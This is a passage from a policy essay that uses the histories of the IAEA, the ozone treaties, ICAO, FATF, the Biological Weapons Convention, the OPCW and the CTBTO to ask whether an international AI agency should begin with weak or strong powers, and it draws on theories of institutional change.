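Many of the 45 states without an Additional Protocol in force have hardly any nuclear industry, so their absence makes little practical difference. The much more important ones in mid-2025 included Brazil, which enriches uranium; Argentina, which has run nuclear power stations since the 1970s; Egypt, which was building its first; and Saudi Arabia, which planned to build one. Brazil and Argentina also check each other's nuclear material accounts through a joint body. Algeria signed the Protocol in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria had not brought it into force by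 the end of 2024. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally for some years and stopped in 2021.

After a state accepts the Protocol, the IAEA must still complete an evaluation before it can give assurance that the state's declarations are complete. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), 134 states, excluding Iran, had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol at the end of 2022. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 of them. For the other 60, it could vouch only for declared material because its evaluation was not finished.

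A smaller gap followed the same pattern. States with very little nuclear material could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most safeguards, including the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA had to trust a state's word that it had too little material to be worth inspecting. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. Twenty years later 13 states still had the old text, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

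The staff have also tried to extend safeguards by changing how they use existing powers. In 2001, starting with Australia, they began designing inspections around a country as a whole instead of each plant. In 2012 several governments objected that the staff had not asked for the Board's formal approval and that judging whole countries could lead to politically motivated conclusions. A resolution ended the dispute by requiring the approach to stay within existing agreements. The IAEA has since refined the method for 45 states, but it had to work within its existing budget, and in almost all of those states the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell.

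### The limits that governments left in place

The nuclear-weapon states have all made "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the IAEA inspects some of their civilian plants. They can withdraw material from inspection under certain conditions. The United States accepts inspections partly to show other countries that being inspected causes no commercial disadvantage, the main complaint of West Germany and Japan when governments drafted the 1971 model agreement. Voluntary offers may answer that complaint, but they don't allow inspectors to examine the weapons programmes.

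The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, would end the exemption for any nuclear-armed state that joined, but none has. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that such a state would have to accept at least a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol. The treaty also requires members without nuclear weapons to keep any Additional Protocol they already had when it took effect. An AI treaty could use a similar clause to stop states withdrawing from inspections they had accepted voluntarily.

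The law on enforcement has changed just as little. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the comprehensive agreements don't use the word "non-compliance" and give the Board more discretion. The Board has used this discretion to soften its reports. It reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action. Von Knebel also cites evidence that a growing split on the Board has steadily reduced the votes for finding states in breach.

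The Security Council can be effective when its permanent members agree. After the Board reported Iran in 2006 over undeclared activities, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions. It suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme. The sanctions came back into force in 2025.

### Iran from 2025

In June 2025 the IAEA knew a great deal about Iran's declared programme. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA measures such stocks in "significant quantities", the approximate amount at which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of uranium-235:

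440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 = 10.6

Iran therefore had enough material for about ten weapons if it enriched it further. Since 2018, inspectors had also been investigating uranium traces found at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had not explained them satisfactorily. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over those traces. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States soon joined in.

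Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not hit (IAEA, 2025). They have not returned to the bombed sites, including the three enrichment plants. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

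Inspections did not go ahead at the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Once the record from seals and cameras breaks off, inspectors have to find and measure the material again. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it can't check. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

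The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors already doubted before the war that Iran's declarations were complete, and now they can't establish whether the declarations are correct either. Their inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

The Board took fifteen months to send the case to the Security Council. It put off the decision three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and then voted to refer the case on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections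 while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an agency like the IAEA needs access to the relevant sites and a reputation for neutrality. He thinks the IAEA largely had both, and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He still favours an IAEA for AI, and thinks the supply of advanced chips is easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies make them. But he doesn't think inspection settles what governments should do when a state refuses to follow the rules.

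Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI agency might track the ten largest data centres but find it much harder to track the top hundred, or to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

His claim about credibility was stronger when the bombing began than it is now. Iran has since accused the IAEA of politically influenced reporting, and Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the Board's referral had no legal basis. But they mostly object to the Board's decisions, not the inspectors' measurements.

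Brundage's argument supports neither a weak nor a strong start, because an agency with full inspection rights from its first day would have the same difficulty if its members disagreed about enforcement. The Iranian case does count against relying on military force as a backstop, which Scher and colleagues include as a last resort in their proposed AI agreement. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors knowing much less about the surviving uranium.

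### Does the IAEA grow through failure?

Von Knebel describes the IAEA's history as a series of failures that each led to stronger measures. Fischer similarly observed that governments with advanced industries tended to keep the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and gave it more to do when things went wrong. He cites the violations by Iraq and North Korea, and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which led governments to strengthen the agency's role in safety.

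The years from 1991 to 1997 fit this account very well, but other periods don't. The 1971 expansion followed from the NPT, which governments signed because they feared new nuclear states, not because IAEA safeguards had failed. The Board tightened the small quantities protocol in 2005 before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Other failures gave the IAEA no new legal authority. In 2003 Libya revealed secret weapons research supplied through an illicit trading network, and evidence emerged of undeclared work in Iran. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. These cases led to inspections, reports and, for some countries, sanctions, but the Board has not approved another model agreement widening inspectors' access since 1997.

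One likely reason is that the early 1990s were unusual, because the Cold War had just ended and the Security Council's permanent members could agree on Iraq. In 2026 two of them voted against even reporting Iran. The IAEA's record suggests that a failure leads to new powers when the strongest states agree on what went wrong. Roughly the same thing happened in the 1960s, when the superpowers came to share a fear of proliferation.

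Another difficulty with relying on failures to strengthen an agency is that someone has to discover them while they can still be corrected. Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme before Iraq had built a bomb, but only because the war over Kuwait had given them access. North Korea, by contrast, had time to finish its weapons.

### The fate of each limit

The years run from the date in the first column to the first important change, or to November 2026 if there has been none. The counts of states are as of June 2025.

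| Early limit | What became of it | Years | Event behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check mainly whether declarations are correct (1971) | Removed in principle in 1992; in practice the IAEA can vouch for completeness only in some states with the Protocol | 21 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
| Routine visits only to agreed points (1971) | Softened in the 138 states with comprehensive agreements and the Protocol; largely unchanged in 45 others | 26 | Iraq and North Korea |
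| Most safeguards suspended for states with little material (1970s) | Softened in 2005; 13 states keep the old text | About 30 | Board decision, with no known violation |
| Each state consents to each safeguards arrangement (1957) | Softened in 1970, when one consent began to cover a state's whole peaceful programme; the Protocol needs separate consent | 13 | Fear of more nuclear-armed states, leading to the NPT |
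| Nuclear-weapon states exempt (1970) | Unchanged in law; they offer some civilian sites voluntarily | 56 | None |
| Enforcement left to the Security Council (1957) | Unchanged | 69 | None |

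## Comparison with other treaty bodies that began weak or strong

The IAEA's record shows which of its early limits lasted, but one agency can't show whether that result is typical. This section compares it with six other international arrangements on the same measures of legal authority, coverage and resources. The ozone treaties, the civil aviation organisation and the task force on money laundering all began weak and gained power. The Biological Weapons Convention began weak and remains so. The chemical weapons inspectorate could inspect from its first day, and the nuclear test ban organisation built a worldwide monitoring network for a treaty that has still not taken effect.

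### The ozone treaties: binding cuts without inspectors

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and sharing information but did not limit any chemical. The same conference called for talks on a protocol, an additional treaty with specific obligations, with the aim of signing it in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from mid-1998.

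Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. An adjustment binds every member after about six months, including any that voted against it. To control a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

In June 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and changed the treaty by both adjustment and amendment. The adjustment, which replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in about eight months. The amendment, which added new chemicals, took about 25 months. In 1992 another adjustment moved the CFC deadline forward to 1996. In practice members have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that wanted to block one knew the others could outvote it.

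The Montreal Protocol's membership grew because members agreed to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and because a fund paid poorer countries' compliance costs. Every UN member has now joined. Verification has grown much less. Governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspectorate checks their factories.

In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, even though governments declared almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the violation because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

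Of the six cases, the ozone regime comes closest to a staged start, since it had a target date for the first binding rules and a procedure for tightening them. But the stages only increased what members had to do, without giving anyone the right to inspect.

### Civil aviation: half a century to compulsory audits

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for international flight. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, while the United States wanted open competition. The delegates never resolved this dispute, and countries have negotiated landing rights with each other ever since. They did agree on shared technical standards. Their treaty, the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947.

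ICAO could set standards from the start, and these bind every member that does not notify it of a difference in national law (Dempsey, 2012). But ICAO could not check whether governments applied them.

Pressure to change this came largely from the United States. A Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island in January 1990, and newspaper reports drew attention to the poor safety records of some foreign airlines. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether other governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. Airlines from countries that failed could not add flights to the United States. Latin American airlines feared the economic effects, and according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, the safety director of Colombia's Avianca warned against any "hidden political agenda". European countries introduced their own checks on foreign aircraft in 1998,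 as FlightGlobal notes.

Meanwhile, ICAO had started a voluntary programme. It assessed 67 states in two years and found that weak supervision was a worldwide problem, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. At a 1997 conference, the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits that used the same method for every state. The ICAO Assembly approved them in October 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999, almost 52 years after ICAO started work. Every state had to sign an identical agreement. Members also agreed that the audits should be used only for safety, as FlightGlobal reported. This answered the airlines' complaint about the American assessments.

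The audits then expanded without a new treaty. At first they covered pilot licensing, airline operations and aircraft airworthiness, and in 2005 ICAO extended them to all its safety-related standards. Under the voluntary programme, only the assessed state saw its results, but from 2004 all members could see the full reports and the public could see summaries. ICAO completed its 1,000th audit activity in March 2023, according to its *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

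ICAO's audit programme now applies to all 193 members, but the agency's funding is less secure. In 2025 the members approved a voluntary fund to help fill gaps in the 2026–2028 budget, according to Aviation Business Journal's *ICAO’s 42nd Assembly Records High Participation*. Warwick described the compulsory audits in 1998 as ICAO's first "enforcement" powers, but its legal authority is narrower than those terms suggest. Its auditors examine how governments supervise airlines, and ICAO can't ground an aircraft. It can publish its concerns and leave other governments to act.

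ICAO's experience is the best support in this comparison for Belfield's plan to begin with evaluations and use the results to build agreement on stronger powers. Its voluntary assessments produced evidence of a problem, and compulsory audits followed within about three years. But governments also knew that the United States would judge them if ICAO didn't, and they probably preferred ICAO. Voluntary tests of AI models might not have the same effect without similar pressure from a large market.

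### Money laundering: pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 as a temporary group of 16 members. In 1990 it published forty recommendations that had no legal force, and its members then began reviewing each other. In each review, experts from other members visit a country, examine its laws and how well its banks and police apply them, and write a report that the full membership discusses.

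In 2000, eleven years after its founding, FATF began to use much stronger pressure. It threatened to suspend Austria's membership over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed to abolish them. It also published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas. Banks are suspicious of customers from listed countries, so their payments become slower and more expensive. Russia changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to FATF's recommendations, most of them through regional groups.

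FATF can also change its rules quickly because it has no treaty to amend. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took seven weeks to add rules on the financing of terrorism.

FATF's power comes from its members' control of the main financial centres. Supporters of a club of AI powers could hope for the same effect from controlling advanced chips, or from making market access conditional on safety testing, as LaForge and Orr propose. But a club's leading members are harder to discipline. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible grade on identifying the real owners of companies, yet FATF did not put it on its grey or black list. An AI club might put useful pressure on small states but much less on the countries where companies develop frontier AI.

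### Biological weapons: still no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing. Defectors exposed the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the convention's failure to detect it to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

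In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and an organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection partly to concern about companies' proprietary information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection, since a model's value lies largely in its weights and training methods.

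Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) broke the deadlock in 2022 by setting up a working group to strengthen the convention. Verification is one of its seven topics, and it decides by consensus. The group closed a session in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It came closer to one in August 2026, when delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

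That percentage makes the agreement look firmer than it is, because delegations can withdraw their support for every agreed paragraph if the whole text fails. On the first day of the August session, several went back on wording they had accepted informally. The chair had set aside the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". Members agreed to enlarge the convention's small support office, but the draft leaves the number of staff blank, according to CBW Events (2026).

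The verification section, if members adopt it, would set up another working group to discuss verification, but it would not create inspections either. In August, delegates were still debating whether anything that group considered could be legally binding. The present group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Members will then take its report to a review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that decisions the conference cannot put into effect immediately may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

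Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that calling the Biological Weapons Convention weak overlooks its success. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he thinks the convention played a major part in that. If he is right, the convention has been useful as a ban, but it has not led to a verification system in 54 years.

### Chemical weapons: inspection from the first day

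Diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together until the early 1970s, when they separated the two issues, accepted a biological ban without verification and continued negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), could inspect military and industrial sites immediately.

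The chemical and biological weapons treaties are the closest history comes to a controlled comparison of a strong start and a weak one. Strong rules on chemical weapons took 25 years to agree, and in that time Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The weak ban on biological weapons came at once, but verification never followed. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample, so the weak start doesn't fully explain the lack of verification. Still, having a treaty in place did not make verification easier to agree on.

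The OPCW has 193 members and about 100 inspectors. It planned 200 industrial inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, below its usual 241. Its greatest success was verifying the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead used gentler methods, such as special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. In March 2026, France and others formally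 requested clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Governments have had reasons to request a challenge inspection. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accuses Russia of the "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". But an accuser may have to reveal intelligence, may anger a powerful ally of the accused, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

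Disuse may also have weakened the power. Members must prepare for inspectors to arrive quickly, but by May 2025, 51 had not named the airports or border crossings inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. A seven-year limit on inspectors' service also makes it harder for the OPCW to keep experienced staff.

Syria shows that strong powers don't guarantee complete declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and amended its original declaration 20 times, and 26 issues remained open in October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Former officials told inspectors about another site only after the Assad government had fallen. According to OPCW (2026), the organization believed when planning the visit that some of the undeclared items there might count as chemical weapons. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021,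 but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, as Wasil recounts. The IAEA faces the same obstacle.

The OPCW started strong but still gained one important power after its founding. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could only establish whether a chemical attack had taken place. A joint investigation with the UN, which the Security Council set up in 2015, named perpetrators, but it lapsed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. It released its fifth report under this power in January 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

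### The nuclear test ban: monitoring before the treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026). It has not taken effect because 44 named states with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

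The treaty also requires its verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the system in advance. The commission, usually known as the CTBTO, has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year. At the end of 2025 it had 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations measure shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles, and they have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared.

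The CTBTO offers its signatories benefits as well as surveillance, because they receive its data within hours of a suspected explosion and can use the same network for tsunami warnings. It has good coverage and resources, but until the treaty takes effect it lacks the most important part of its legal authority, the right to inspect the site of a suspected test.

Governments could use the same arrangement for an AI treaty, funding a preparatory body to test methods of monitoring data centres while they were still ratifying it. This would save time if they ever agreed to inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend combining the CTBTO's continuous monitoring with an organisation modelled on the OPCW. However, other countries can detect an underground explosion from their own territory, whereas most monitoring of AI would need the cooperation of the state or company concerned.

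### Which clauses made growth easier

The six cases differ most clearly in how members can change the rules. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments and ICAO's standards can bind members without a new round of ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar short procedure for technical changes to its annexes. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added that group of chemicals to the most strictly controlled list, and the change took effect 27 months later, in June 2020.

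Ordinary treaty amendments are much less predictable. One amendment to the Chicago Convention in the 1950s needed 42 ratifications (United Nations, 1959). The ICAO Assembly adopted another in September 1962 that concerned only how many states could call an extraordinary meeting, and it did not take effect until September 1975, according to a note in ICAO's published text of the convention. If compulsory audits had needed an amendment, they might have come many years later. ICAO avoided an amendment by combining an Assembly resolution with a standard agreement for each state to sign.

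Whether a treaty body can gain powers also depends on who can block its decisions. In the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, a single delegation can stop a text that all the others accept. OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds vote when they fail to reach consensus, and they used such a vote to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks, despite 24 objections. FATF also works by consensus, but it has far fewer members, and most of the countries on its lists had no vote. The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it, and three have never signed. Fourteen conferences held to speed up its entry into force have not overcome that requirement. The AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would face a similar risk, because it depends on both the United States and China.

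The fast procedures have changed which chemicals members must control, how much they may produce and which technical standards they must meet, but none has given inspectors a new right to enter a site. ICAO needed each state's signature for its audits, and the IAEA needed each state's consent to the Additional Protocol. This is a further reason to put the right of inspection in an AI agency's founding treaty, as the IAEA's drafters did. Details that will change, such as computing thresholds, could go in an annex that members can revise quickly.

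### Is aviation a better model for AI than nuclear control?

In November 2026 a new argument for an "ICAO for AI" appeared. Governments kept nuclear technology secret from the beginning, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. People can copy and modify software so easily that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible. ICAO made progress by agreeing on safety and leaving commercial disputes to separate deals, and an AI agency could leave export controls and access to computing power to smaller groups of countries. Aviation also encourages people to report mistakes by protecting honest reports from punishment, which has helped make flying very safe.

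An incident registry like the one 400 scientists requested would work better if developers could report near misses without fear of prosecution. Common standards would also help companies that test AI models, because they currently have no agreed benchmark.

Aviation is a weaker guide to the most serious AI risks, because almost everyone involved wants flying to be safe. A crash harms the airline that cut corners, and no country gains an advantage from unsafe aircraft. At the Chicago conference, the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia joked that "everybody is against bad weather". ICAO's auditors look for poor supervision and don't have to find forbidden aircraft that a government is hiding. An AI developer or government, by contrast, might gain a great deal by skipping safety precautions, and most of the harm could fall on others.

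Aviation also learned from accidents that were terrible but limited, whereas regulators may not get many chances to learn from a dangerous AI system. Separating safety from competition would be harder for AI than for aviation, because fast development is itself a safety problem. Proposals to monitor chips and data centres, which are much easier to find than software, weaken the claim that verification is nearly impossible.

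ICAO took almost four times as long to get compulsory audits as the IAEA took to get its model for general inspection, so the history of aviation doesn't support a relaxed view of timing either. The aviation model suits safety standards and incident reporting. Nuclear and chemical inspection, despite their failures, are closer precedents for limits that a powerful state might want to break in secret.

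### What six chosen cases can support

The table gives the years from the start of each arrangement to its most important increase in power.

| Arrangement | First powers | Powers in 2026 | Years | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties | Research and information exchange (1985) | Binding phase-outs and reporting; no inspectors | 2.5 | Antarctic ozone loss; a negotiating target already set |
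| ICAO | Technical standards (1947) | Compulsory audits of government supervision | 52 | Accidents; American assessments of foreign regulators |
| FATF | Study and recommendations (1989) | Peer reviews and public blacklists | 11 | Members' control of financial centres |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Consultation and complaints to the Security Council (1972 text) | The same, with voluntary reports | None in 54 | Consensus rule; United States' rejection of the 2001 protocol |
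| OPCW | Routine and challenge inspections (1997) | The same, plus identifying attackers in Syria | 21 | Chemical attacks in Syria; a majority vote |
| CTBTO | Preparing a monitoring network (1996) | Network about nine-tenths complete; no on-site inspection | None in 30 for inspection | Nine missing ratifications |

Three of the four weak starters grew, but that is not a success rate of 75%. If only 40% of all weak bodies ever grew, a random group of four would still contain at least three that did about 18% of the time:

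4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.4⁴ = 0.18

These four are not a random sample either. Like the IAEA, the ozone treaties and ICAO are well known partly because they grew, and bodies that stayed weak attract less attention. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments have coordinated export controls on weapons and sensitive technology since 1996, still works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its lists. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 asks states to give notice of ballistic missile launches but still has no means of verification. Adding these two lowers the share that grew from three in four to three in six. The strong designs are a selected group too, because a plan that governments reject, such as Baruch's in 1946 or the biological protocol in 2001, leaves no organisation to include in the table.

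The count also depends on what "stronger" means. The ozone treaties gained binding limits, while only ICAO and FATF gained regular visits by outside experts. None of the four gained the right to search for something a state was hiding, the power that matters most to people worried about secret AI projects.

These cases show that weak bodies sometimes gain power and sometimes do not. They also suggest a pattern worth testing on other examples. In all three cases of growth, members could penalize countries that stayed out or failed to comply by restricting trade in chemicals, flights to the United States or access to banks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable penalty. The IAEA also relied on American suppliers to extend its coverage in the 1960s. A weak AI agency would have a better chance of gaining powers if its members controlled something other states needed, and advanced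 chips are the obvious candidate.

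## Theories of how international institutions grow or become fixed

Control over chips, markets or banks may explain why some weak bodies gained power, but six cases can't show how such pressure turns into new rules. Political scientists have proposed general explanations of how institutions grow or stagnate. Most of them studied welfare states, technology markets or environmental talks, so applying their ideas to an AI agency requires some inference.

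### Soft law and hard law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and apply. Soft law is weaker on one or more of these features, each of which can vary independently. The IAEA's 1961 rules were precise but bound no state by themselves, while the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectorate.

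Supporters of a weak start expect soft law to harden in roughly this way:

1. Governments adopt a vague or voluntary standard because they don't yet know what a good rule would look like.
2. They apply it at home and find out what works and whether other countries follow it.
3. Officials and companies adjust their habits, which makes a binding rule cheaper to accept.
4. Governments make the standard binding, or let a third party check it.

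Abbott and Snidal explain well why governments might start with soft law. It is easier to agree on, leaves room for uncertainty, intrudes less on sovereignty and helps governments with different interests to compromise. But they don't treat it mainly as a stage on the way to hard law, since governments often prefer soft law in its own right.

Only some of the reasons for choosing soft law fade with time. Experience reduces uncertainty, so a government that accepted only voluntary tests of AI models because nobody knew how to test them might accept compulsory tests later. But a government that refused to let foreigners into its data centres will probably still object ten years later. Belfield's plan to begin with evaluations is therefore more convincing as a route to binding test standards than to inspection.

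Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, although scholars had mostly treated them as alternatives or complements. International law has no overall hierarchy, so a government that dislikes a strict treaty can support a milder text elsewhere and present it as the proper standard. If a weak AI agency published a voluntary code, a government that opposed inspection could cite the code as the international consensus.

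### A small club that admits others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a few committed states can often cooperate more deeply if they start alone and admit others later than if they bring everyone in at the beginning.

For example, suppose five states want 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 inspections a year at each large data centre. If all five set up an agency and decide by simple majority, they settle on 6, because a majority would vote for 6 over any other number. Now suppose that only the three states that want the most inspections set it up. They settle on 8, and they write into the treaty that changing the number takes a two-thirds majority.

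The other two states then join. Three of the five members now want fewer than 8 inspections, but their 60% of the vote is not enough to change the number. The agency keeps 8 inspections, although the same five members would have chosen 6 if they had all joined at the start.

The argument assumes that the club is useful while it is small, that its members can withhold something from outsiders, and that newcomers accept the existing rules. If members have nothing to withhold, reluctant states will never join on the club's terms. FATF met these conditions reasonably well with 16 members, because those members controlled the main financial centres.

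A club on frontier AI would have trouble meeting the first condition unless it included both the United States and China, because its members would otherwise restrain their own developers while a rival did not. The last condition is doubtful too, since a country as important as China could insist on renegotiating the terms before it joined.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's theory supports starting with strong powers over a few states and then admitting more, though people sometimes cite it in favour of modest beginnings in general. The IAEA did the opposite, admitting almost every state and asking very little of them, so the theory doesn't support copying it.

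### New rules beside old ones

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen explain how institutions can change a great deal without any dramatic break. They distinguish four ways:

- Displacement: new rules replace the old ones.
- Layering: new rules appear beside the old ones, which stay in force.
- Drift: the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world around them does.
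- Conversion: the rules stay the same, but people interpret or apply them for a new purpose.

Which of these happens depends mainly on how easily defenders of the existing rules can block change and how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

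Layering works when reformers can add new rules but cannot repeal old ones. In several European countries, conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones and hoped people would gradually switch to them. Small additions can together change how the whole system works.

The voluntary Additional Protocol is a clear case of layering at the IAEA because it left the 1971 model in place. The Board's 1992 decision to use a neglected right in existing agreements to search for undeclared material looks more like conversion.

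Conversion can make a weak law strong. In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with discrimination at work, but deliberately made it weak. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring court cases, and judges read the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, who draw on the political scientist Robert Lieberman, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

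This is the theoretical literature's most encouraging precedent for an AI agency that starts weak, but the commission had two advantages that international bodies usually lack. American courts could bind employers who disagreed with their rulings, and organised groups had a direct interest in bringing cases. IAEA staff had no court to back them when several governments challenged their new methods in 2012.

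Officials and interested parties can also weaken a rule by reinterpreting it. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed laws to strengthen trade unions inside companies. Hostile employers used ambiguities in the text to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them. A company could similarly weaken a loosely worded duty to report AI incidents by sending the agency many trivial reports.

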